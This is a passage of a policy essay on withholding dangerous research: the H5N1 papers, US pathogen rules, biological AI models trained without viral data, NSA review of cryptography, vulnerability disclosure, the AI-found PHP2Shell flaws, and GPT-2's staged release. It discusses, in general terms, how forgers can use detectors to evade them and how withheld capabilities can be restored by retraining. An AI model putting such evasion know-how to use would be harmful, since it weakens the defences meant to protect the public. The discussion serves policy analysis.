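On 20 April, NIH announced that the health secretary had accepted the board's recommendations, in a statement listed in its *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government granted an export licence. Nobody is publicly known to have used either paper to cause harm. That fits the majority's view, but the dissenters were worried about a rare catastrophe, and fourteen years without one is weak evidence that the risk was small.

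### Osterholm's complaint and NIH's reply

Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, was one of the six who voted against Fouchier's paper. On 12 April he wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, and somebody leaked the letter. He believed NIH had designed the agenda and speaker list "to produce the outcome that occurred", although he did not suggest a sinister motive. He thought officials had been more interested in getting the government out of a difficult position than in carefully weighing risks and benefits. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) summarises the letter. Osterholm directs CIDRAP, a research centre, but its account largely agrees with Maher's in *Nature*.

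Osterholm objected mainly to the experts. Those who told the board how hard it would be to copy the experiments did similar research themselves, so the decision would affect their own work. Nobody working on the front line to track and control H5N1 spoke, and specialists had told Osterholm that the data would change little in affected countries without major new resources. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever attended. It had not covered the possibility that careless researchers would repeat the work in laboratories without proper precautions. He also reported that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further finding, not included in the manuscript, which would raise the same questions. He thought the board had only put off the problem until the next paper. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper in full, said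 the letter made valid points.

Patterson replied on 25 April. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she denied designing the agenda to produce a particular result. She wrote that the board's task had been to judge the revised papers, and that Osterholm was wrong to think it had been asked to reconsider its old decision. She said NIH had sent members a draft agenda on 21 March and could find no comments from him. She also said that an official from the agriculture department and a senior WHO official had represented the people who track the virus. She described the board's own members as impartial experts, and said most of them had judged that the papers would not immediately help an attacker. Many had also told her that the security briefing was thorough.

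Osterholm said he had recommended several disinterested experts whom NIH did not invite, but Patterson said NIH had received no suggestions from him. Her reply about who was at the meeting is only partly convincing. WHO's consultation had already favoured full publication, so a WHO official was unlikely to supply the missing scepticism. The board's members also could not easily replace independent witnesses on technical questions outside their specialities. However, Osterholm presented some of the missing arguments at the meeting himself, and the board recorded the minority's reasons alongside the majority's.

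The problem he described is hard to avoid in a small field. The people who best understand a dangerous experiment are usually those who do similar ones, and they have the most to lose from restrictions. A board may misunderstand the work without them, but it may underestimate the danger if it hears mostly from them.

### American rules since 2024

The board also thought that review should begin before a manuscript is finished, because by then the researchers have done the work, other people know about it, and the remaining choices are all poor. On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government issued a policy requiring regular review of federally funded research on certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. American rules have since focused on which experiments receive public money, an approach closer to Asilomar's than to redacting papers.

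In May 2024 the White House widened the range of studies that needed special review. The rules were still narrower than a proposal officials had made the year before, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give the policy an A minus. His main complaint was that the public would learn little about the risky projects the government reviewed.

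Those rules were due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacement rules and suspended federal funding for work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful. Agencies paused 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's Chinese-language report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines for new rules had passed without any being issued.

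The replacement came on 20 July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that is likely enough to make a biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways, such as by helping it spread, if serious harm to society could follow. A new independent body must review work that might come close to this line and confirm that it does not cross it. Violators can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years. The ban would probably cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's, since the seven ways include making an agent more transmissible and changing which species it can infect. The government says it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work.

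The policy is much less strict about publication. Institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security, and a project's safety plan may include warning a journal before submission. Editors "could consider" a stricter review than usual but are not required to. The policy creates no system for sharing sensitive methods with selected readers, although the board had called for one fourteen years earlier.

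Scientists on both sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate such work have criticised the wording. Lipsitch said officials could apply the policy in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had welcomed the 2024 rules with some reservations, thinks the new rules are meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) warned that shutting down such broadly defined categories of research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

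Much depends on the instructions each funding agency has to write. One passage of the policy gives agencies 120 days to write them, a period that ended in mid-November 2026, and another gives them 180 days, which runs to mid-January 2027. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects NIH had flagged stay on hold until its own requirements are in place.

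### Mirror life and biological AI models

The policy's ban also covers mirror organisms, which nobody has made. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. In a mirror bacterium, they would all be reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism, and that it could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They asked researchers not to create one and funders not to pay for the attempt.

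These scientists publicized their warning even though it could attract people who would misuse the work. Their timing probably reduced that risk, because the necessary techniques were still years away. The warning therefore gave funders time to act without giving anyone a usable method. Researchers still disagree about whether a ban is premature, and Huxiu reports that no government has yet outlawed the work.

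Purely computational biology is exempt from the 2026 policy unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make a dangerous design in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group of agencies to monitor AI developments, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). For now, developers of biological AI models mostly decide for themselves what to withhold.

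Some developers withhold data from a model during training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released Evo 2 in February 2025. The model learns patterns in DNA much as a language model learns patterns in text, and can predict the effects of mutations or propose new sequences. Its developers trained it on genomes from across the living world but left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. They found that it performed poorly on those viruses, as intended. EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, also removed data on viruses and certain toxins before training the open version of ESM3 in 2024.

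This approach suits an open-weight release because the developer cannot control how the model is used afterward. But it also makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who study the same viruses. The Geneva group had seen that a capable reader can restore what is cut from a redacted paper, and this approach has the same weakness. Many viral genomes are in public databases, and anyone who has Evo 2's weights can train it further on them. That takes skill and computing power, and turning a computer's design into a working virus also takes laboratory skill. Current AI may not easily supply that laboratory skill. A 2026 trial found that AI help made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks.

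## Delayed disclosure in computer security and whether it suits AI

Thirty years before the influenza board met, American academics agreed to a voluntary review of papers on cryptography, the science of making codes. Until the 1970s the government had done most of the advanced work in the field, largely through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign messages and protects American ones. The NSA feared that other countries would learn from academic papers how to make codes it could not break, or that their existing codes were weak.

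### The NSA and the cryptographers

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium on related work. He warned that publishing or presenting such research might break the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, but reporters found that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own, according to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982).

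Hellman had earlier asked NSA staff which subjects to avoid, but they would not tell him (Corrigan-Gibbs, 2014). A Stanford lawyer now advised him that publishing was legal, but added that the university could not go to jail for him if a court found him guilty. Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, with the students beside him on stage, because the lawyer thought a long court case would be harder on a student than on a professor. The government took no action.

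George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device, and the university applied for a patent on it. Six months later, in 1978, the Patent Office ordered Davida not to disclose how the device worked and told him he could face two years in prison if he did. The office gave no reason and no end date. After Davida and others protested, the government lifted the order that June.

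By then the NSA was running out of legal ways to stop cryptographers from publishing. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) reports that in May 1978 Justice Department lawyers had concluded in an internal memorandum that using the arms-export rules for this was unconstitutional. Inman tried to get a new law, but an internal NSA history describes his bill as "dead on arrival". In a public speech he acknowledged that some people thought the government had too much power over private cryptography, but said, "my concern is that the government has too little", according to *Regulating Contested Reality* in Technology's Stories.

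At Inman's request, the American Council on Education convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and so could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. Their 1981 plan invited authors to send the NSA a manuscript when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any changes it wanted, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Taking part was voluntary for both authors and journals, and so was complying with the review.

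Davida, also a member, was the only one to dissent. He opposed any restraint, arguing that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also thought a voluntary scheme might be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA could cite the group's report as evidence that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two, and it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. It still worried that a major breakthrough might be published. How many researchers took part is less clear. Pierce called the scheme a failure and quoted a book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Five years later, Markoff (1989), in *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, reported that many cryptographers did submit their work, and that the NSA said it approved about 93% of papers.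 Neither approval figure includes papers that were never submitted.

Markoff's story was about a paper that Ralph Merkle, one of the two students from 1977, had written at the technology company Xerox. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish the paper, though the NSA said it had no record of a review. Someone who had read the paper for Merkle passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant, who sent it to more than 8,000 computer sites around the world. As in Paris in 1939, one person's decision was enough to make the research public, though Merkle said he disagreed with it.

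Accounts differ on when the review ended. Inman recalled that it ran for a decade and then "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for cryptography. A 1994 report by the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) described it as still running, with few requests from the NSA and no lasting harm to research. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) agreed, but it relied on the ACM report and so adds little independent support. The review probably faded without anyone formally ending it. Wallerstein had noted that it suited an unusually small field, with a few dozen researchers who mostly knew each other, fewer than 100 papers a year, and one agency expert enough to read them all. Commercial demand for cryptography then brought in many more people. The review never became compulsory, as Davida had feared it would, and the NSA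 turned to influencing research grants and national standards instead.

### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a security researcher discovers that a specially written request lets a stranger run programs on a web server. She reports this privately to the software's maker, with enough detail for its engineers to reproduce the problem, and sets a date, commonly 90 days away, when she will publish. The engineers write a fix, called a patch, check that it breaks nothing else, and release it. She then publishes the details, sometimes after a further wait so that users can install the patch.

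A disclosure deadline pressures the software maker to fix the flaw. Repairs cost money and can upset customers whose programs depend on the old behaviour, so a maker who expects the flaw to stay secret has reason to delay. Secrecy also gives users limited protection, because someone else may find the same flaw. Once the patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed, so withholding the explanation mostly keeps it from users who need to know how urgent the update is.

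Delayed disclosure depends on the flaw being cheap to repair. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, use this quarrel to show what happens when researchers carry one field's habits into another, a mistake they thought AI researchers were also making.

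### The balance between attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether publishing a result increases or reduces deliberate misuse. They set aside the other benefits of open science, so publishing a result might still be worthwhile even if it increases misuse.

How much publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves, learn it from each other, or read it soon in another research group's paper. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore this last possibility, since every group could use it as an excuse, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. The effect also depends on whether attackers can use what is published. They may not keep up with the research or understand it, and a paper may leave out things they need. Sometimes they can use defensive knowledge to evade defenses,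 for example by studying a detector to learn how to avoid it.

Publication therefore makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". Brundage and colleagues had noted that code and trained models take less skill to use than a description, so who falls into the zone depends on what a developer releases. Weights also help people who cannot afford to train a model.

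Defenders, too, benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. The benefit also depends on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it. The table compares a typical software flaw with a program that writes convincing text.

| Question | Software flaw | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, since flaws are easier to find than scientific results | Some governments might, but many criminals lack the skill or computing power |
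| Can attackers use it? | Easily, if working attack code comes with it | Easily with the weights, less so with only a paper |
| Did defenders already know? | Often not, since a program may hide many flaws | Often, since the misuse is obvious and large platforms employ AI experts |
| Who will work on a solution? | The maker, and often outside programmers | Large platforms and academic researchers |
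| Does an effective solution exist? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Detectors help, but forgers can learn to evade them |
| Can the solution spread? | Quickly, through automatic updates | Slowly, if readers must change what they trust |

Their argument that openness protects less well in AI rests mostly on the last two rows. AI systems imitate things people do, so misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising people by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about real callers.

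Detectors can also help forgers. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model that writes fake news, to study defences against it. When the team used a detector to remove the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. A forger with a copy of the detector could do the same screening. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would help misuse more than prevent it in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They reasoned from the features of each field rather than counting cases, so their comparison does not determine what to do with any particular paper.

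The Grover team released its model, first to researchers who asked for the weights and later to everyone. Rowan Zellers, one of its developers, argued that malicious groups could easily build their own, and that defenders need to study a real attack. A model that writes fake articles can also help detect them. This argument is strongest when the likely attackers are as capable as the laboratory, because withholding the model then mainly hinders defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all attackers, many of whom have less talent and computing power than a government.

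The cryptography dispute also suggests that the people deciding whether to withhold research may not know who the defenders are. Inman recalled that when he took over the NSA, he thought governments and drug dealers were the only buyers of encryption. Stanford researchers told him that businesses would need it to protect their computers. Decades later he said that foreign governments had adopted the new codes more slowly than he had feared. If he faced the decision again, he said, he would ask how quickly researchers could make the codes available to protect private information. An AI laboratory may be just as bad at guessing who would benefit from a withheld model. The comparison is limited, though, because encryption is itself a defence, unlike a text generator.

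Models that find software flaws are a different case because the software they threaten can be patched. A laboratory can give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did by restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### The PHP patches of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers released emergency patches for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that let a stranger run code on a server. Both had been in the software for more than a decade. A security audit found one of them in 2024, but nobody knew at the time how to use it to take over a server. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that PHP's security team, which worked by consensus, later could not agree on a repair because each option risked breaking existing programs or causing other problems. Work stalled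 and restarted for months.

A team at the security company Calif then used AI to build working attacks, which showed that the danger was real (Whittaker, 2026, *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*). Researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, and OpenAI said that AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). OpenAI may be right, but an attacker could have used such old flaws without anyone noticing.

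News of the vulnerability leaked before the announcement, and the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, published information earlier than planned. Many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the vulnerability before sites were patched. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October, the day the patches were released.

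Amazon had recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days earlier, but could not tell whether it would have worked on real systems, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026). Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempts multiplied soon after the release and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass break-ins. However, a suspected China-linked attacker used AI help to take full control of 25 servers and broke into a network affiliated with the US government, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated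 Network* (2026).

Irei asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted. The small number of known break-ins could mean that the attack was hard to carry out at scale, or that patching and closing sites had worked.

PHP's developers fixed the flaws in less than the customary 90 days, counting from August, when the flaws first drew serious attention. Even so, someone tried an attack before they finished. It isn't clear whether that person had heard about the flaws or found them independently. If AI makes independent discovery more likely, waiting becomes riskier. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw that defenders are keeping secret. Their chance of finding it within three months is 1 − 0.95^3, or 14%. If AI raises the monthly chance to 30%, the three-month chance rises to 66%. Cutting the delay to one month lowers the chance to 30%, but only if the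 patch is ready by then.

AI can also help engineers write patches, but writing code was only part of the delay at PHP. The developers had to agree on which programs they were willing to break, and then the owners of millions of websites had to install the patch. On the day the patch came out, some operators were still working out whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). A month later, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported a related flaw that reopened the same route into servers.

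## GPT-2 and release in stages, 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and, "as an experiment in responsible disclosure", published a much smaller version instead of the full one. The term comes from computer security, but nobody could patch the misuse of a text generator as they would a software flaw. Over the next nine months OpenAI released three larger versions, ending with the full model on 5 November. By then outsiders had already put comparable models online.

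### The announcement

GPT-2 learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. A person types an opening, and the model extends it word by word. Given two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it produced a news story featuring a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) estimated that the model wrote something reasonable about half the time on topics common in its training data, such as Brexit. The model did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

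The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI had also trained three smaller versions. At first it published only the smallest, which had 124 million parameters, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions. It feared people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam.

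OpenAI acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped only to limit how many would do so at first, and to give the field time to discuss such systems. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months but did not promise to release anything more. It first described its plan as staged release in May, with each new version larger than the last.

### How OpenAI reached the decision

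The fullest account of the decision is in Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers and laboratory staff, most of whom are given pseudonyms. A senior OpenAI employee he calls Cameron remembered using GPT-2 in an airport around the end of 2018 to write fake news about Brexit and about the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. Cameron sent samples to colleagues, noting how many attempts each had taken, and they grew more alarmed. Some people had already told him not to release the model before the American midterm elections in November 2018.

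Cameron gave two reasons for withholding the model, the risk of misuse and a symbolic one. He thought researchers had to start changing their publishing habits before the change became urgent, or they would not be ready in time. A Google blog post in January 2019 added some pressure by listing "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a related design. OpenAI's staff expected Google to publish such work in the usual way, and wanted to shape the discussion first.

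The two reasons for releasing GPT-2 in stages call for different evidence. Finding little misuse was a good reason to release the model if the concern was GPT-2 itself. But if the purpose was to practise for more dangerous models, staging the release need not have been a mistake even if GPT-2 turned out to be harmless.

There is little record of disagreement inside the company. Shevlane describes worry and confusion among the staff, but identifies nobody who argued for publishing the full model at once and does not say who made the final decision. The two employees he quotes most on the subject worked on policy and were defending an approach they had helped design. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, also covers GPT-2. In a Big Think interview about the book, the discussion of the model concerned outside experts who had dismissed the company's warnings. Hao also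 said that the founders had wanted to dominate AI development from the beginning and had a good story about why this was right. Even if that is true of the founders in 2015, it doesn't explain why policy staff wanted to withhold a particular model three years later.

### What OpenAI learned between releases

| Date in 2019 | Newly released version | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | The full model could help people produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
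| May | 355 million | Many groups could already train something similar, and it was much less risky than the full model |
| 20 August | 774 million | Readers often believed GPT-2's text, and detectors were not accurate enough |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | The full model was only slightly more convincing than the last one, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

(OpenAI first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, and later corrected them.)

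For the May release, OpenAI relied mostly on its own judgement. In April one of Cameron's colleagues had pointed out that they had far too little research to make good decisions about the larger models. OpenAI then gave four university groups access to those models under a legal agreement. The groups at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how people might misuse the models' text. A group in Oregon looked for bias, and one in Texas tested whether software could still recognise the text after someone had retrained the model.

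Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell tested whether readers found GPT-2's news articles credible. According to OpenAI's August update, 72% of one group did, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out some of the better samples, as a propagandist would, so the result is better evidence about a propaganda team using GPT-2 than about the model working alone. OpenAI said such findings made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the 774-million-parameter version in the same announcement.

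A later Cornell survey compared the different sizes of GPT-2. Readers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10. The 774-million version, released in August, scored 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the larger increase had come with the version that was already public. OpenAI said in November that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The benchmark in August had been a newspaper, but now it was a model that anyone could already download, which made the extra risk look small. Staged release tends to have this effect because each version makes the next one look like a minor step.

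The Middlebury researchers, who study terrorism and extremism, trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The retrained models could write propaganda for each ideology, and detection software performed poorly on their output. This was evidence of a real danger but a weak argument for holding back only the full model, because extremists could retrain the smaller versions, whose weights were already public.

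OpenAI also estimated in August that a practical detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing detectors had accuracies in the low to mid 90s. By November it had built one that caught about 95% of the full model's text. The remaining gap matters because most writing online comes from people. Suppose a website checks a million genuine posts and 10,000 machine-written ones with a detector that is 95% accurate on both. It will catch 9,500 of the fakes but also flag 50,000 genuine posts, so about five in six flagged posts will be genuine. At 99.9% accuracy, it will catch 9,990 fakes and flag 1,000 genuine posts, so only about one in eleven flagged posts will be genuine.

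OpenAI therefore argued that publishing the full model would help researchers build better detectors, rather than claiming that detection had made the model safe to publish. It acknowledged that publishing would also help people trying to evade those detectors.

OpenAI monitored online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no evidence that they had done it. They seemed to know little about machine learning, and most of the discussion followed the press coverage in February and had died down by May. This was reassuring about amateurs but less informative about governments and other well-funded groups, which don't plan their operations on public forums.

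### How much time the delay gained

On 22 August 2019, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model. This was 189 days after OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February and 75 days before it released the original. During those 75 days, anyone could download the copy, which generally scored a little worse than the full GPT-2 but better than the 774-million version on standard tests of word prediction.

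Shevlane estimates the delay at between four and seven months, depending on what counts as a similar model. In late May the Grover team published the training code for its fake-news generator. It vetted researchers who asked for the largest version's weights mainly by searching for their names on Google. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2 that gave users more control over the style and subject of the text. The Grover team released its largest version the same month, saying this could do little harm now that similar models were public.

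All these figures measure how long the public waited for a download. The delay mainly affected people who could run a model but not train one, since skilled groups could build a comparable model much sooner. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and any large government agency could presumably have done the same without telling anyone.

The cost of training also limited how many groups could copy GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, valued the computing time at about $50,000. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone prepared to wait more than a month could do it for under $10,000. By 2024 the price of training a model of this class had fallen to about $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024). Larger models can take longer to copy. Outsiders were much slower to reproduce GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020 and which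 took over 100 times as much computing to train as GPT-2.

OpenAI's choices probably shortened its lead. The Grover and Brown teams both wanted to study GPT-2 and built their own models when they could not get the access they needed. The publicity made copying the model more attractive, as did Google, which gave several of these projects free use of its specialised processors. Gokaslan thought Google wanted papers that showed off its hardware, at a time when its processors were the easiest way to train such a model. According to him, the Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly because it did not want headlines about handing out dangerous computing power.

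### Connor Leahy and the Brown students

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced in June 2019 that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on it, using computing time from Google that he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. He also admired hackers and distrusted authority, and GPT-2's reputation as dangerous had made it "much cooler" to copy.

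Leahy emailed OpenAI, and by the next day he was on a call with Jack Clark, its policy director. Clark described how propagandists might use the model and mentioned Russia's social-media campaign during its annexation of Crimea. Leahy came away somewhat more worried but still inclined to publish. Then he spoke to Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. Shlegeris told him that publishing GPT-2 would probably do little direct harm. In his view, the important question was whether AI researchers would get used to taking their time over releases, because future systems might be far more dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to become known as the first person to break the new norm, and he regretted having helped mock cautious researchers.

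The argument that persuaded Leahy to withhold his model included the concession that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. His decision also kept little capability from the public, because his model turned out to be much weaker than the original. Zellers, of the Grover team, thought Leahy had got nearly everything right but had trained the model on too little data.

Gokaslan and Cohen saw the ease of copying GPT-2 as a reason to publish. They wrote that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had done it, so many others could too. They thought secrecy offered little protection against those people, and agreed with Zellers that a public model would help defenders. They also wanted to let other researchers build on the model and compare later ones with it.

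Their claim that anyone could do it was a little too strong. They had adapted code from the Grover team and used about $500,000 worth of free computing, though Gokaslan said they had wasted most of it on extra versions that were no better than the first. When their post mentioned the $500,000, a reader asked whether "you can too" applied only to people with half a million dollars to spare. They removed the figure because they thought it was misleading.

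Clark had tried to talk Leahy out of publishing, but nobody from OpenAI's policy team did the same with the students, who had not told the team about their plans. They had emailed technical questions to some of the scientists behind GPT-2 and got no answer. A conversation might not have changed their minds anyway. That criminals can easily make their own model matters a great deal if waiting is meant to keep the model from them, but hardly at all if it is meant, as Shlegeris argued, to build a habit of caution for later.

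### Companies that waited

Several companies followed OpenAI's schedule. Hugging Face, which strongly favours open publication, trained its own GPT-2 but said it would not release a larger version until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the risk of fake news but limited its release out of respect for colleagues "who have thought hard about these issues". The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a much larger model and published the code but not the weights. Cameron attributed NVIDIA's decision to fear of bad publicity.

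Shevlane argues that companies found it easier to cooperate because their managers can review a paper and block it, and because they employ policy staff and lawyers who worry about what gets published. A university has much less control over what its researchers publish. But a few cooperative companies could not keep the model secret, because it took only one group that disagreed to make a copy public, as in the unilateralist's curse.

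Salesforce defended its release of CTRL by arguing that other researchers needed the model to reproduce results and combat misuse, and that scientists could not be relied on to regulate themselves. Before the release, it had sought advice from staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that was developing guidelines on publication. They gave Salesforce questions to consider but did not recommend publishing.

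OpenAI's final report on GPT-2 recommended better methods of weighing the benefits of a release against its risks, arrangements for many outside groups to help analyse those risks, and channels through which organisations could discuss unreleased work. The last recommendation came from experience, as OpenAI had complained in August that it often did not know whom to contact at another organisation, and that discussing unreleased systems meant revealing trade secrets. The Brown students, who were outside OpenAI, had met much the same problem.

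### The critics and the replies

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers criticised the February announcement, but people working on AI policy were mostly pleased that somebody had begun to develop norms for risky research, even if GPT-2 was not especially dangerous.

Some critics called the announcement a publicity stunt. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists in advance, and some of them got to try the model before outside scientists could. The company was also raising money that year as it moved away from being purely a non-profit. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* noted that advance briefings under embargo are normal, and reported Clark's explanation that OpenAI did not expect to stop bad actors by holding back the model but wanted to start a conversation. Shevlane points out that any laboratory would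 have had trouble avoiding this charge, because staged release makes sense only if a model can do something new, and announcing that it can is also a claim to scientific credit. One researcher thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but wrong to explain itself to the press first.

Critics also complained that withholding GPT-2 made it harder for academics to check OpenAI's claims and find defences. Zellers said OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of one of the smaller unreleased versions, without the weights or any way to change how it chose words, which made the research he had in mind impossible. An OpenAI policy employee replied that many of the important questions were not technical. Predicting how people might use GPT-2 to topple a government, for example, takes experts on disinformation, whom the company was consulting. That is a fair reason to consult other experts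 too, but it doesn't justify keeping the model from computer scientists. OpenAI's better reason was that any laboratory with a copy might leak it. Shevlane doubts that research on defences would have solved as much as Zellers hoped, but agrees that the plan would have worked better if more researchers could have studied the model.

Critics also thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Delip Rao, a language-technology researcher, said it had not spent enough time proving that GPT-2 was dangerous. Another researcher mocked the idea that a small improvement on a standard test had turned a language model into a threat. The test measures how well a model predicts the words of Wikipedia articles, and lower scores are better. GPT-2 had scored 17.48, against a previous record of 18.3. But OpenAI's staff were worried by how convincing whole passages had become, which the test did not measure.

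The website The Gradient published essays for and against releasing the full model. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop and argued that society would learn to distrust fake text as it had learned to distrust doctored pictures. The reply, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, warned about fake grassroots campaigns, in which a company or government invents public support. Such a campaign needs many short, varied comments, so GPT-2's trouble staying coherent over several pages would not matter much. The Photoshop comparison also works less well here, because a reader who doubts every comment may still be impressed by how many there are.

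Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai also argued for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). But he said he was making that case because it had received little thoughtful attention and that he wasn't ready to say whether OpenAI should have published the model.

### Later judgements

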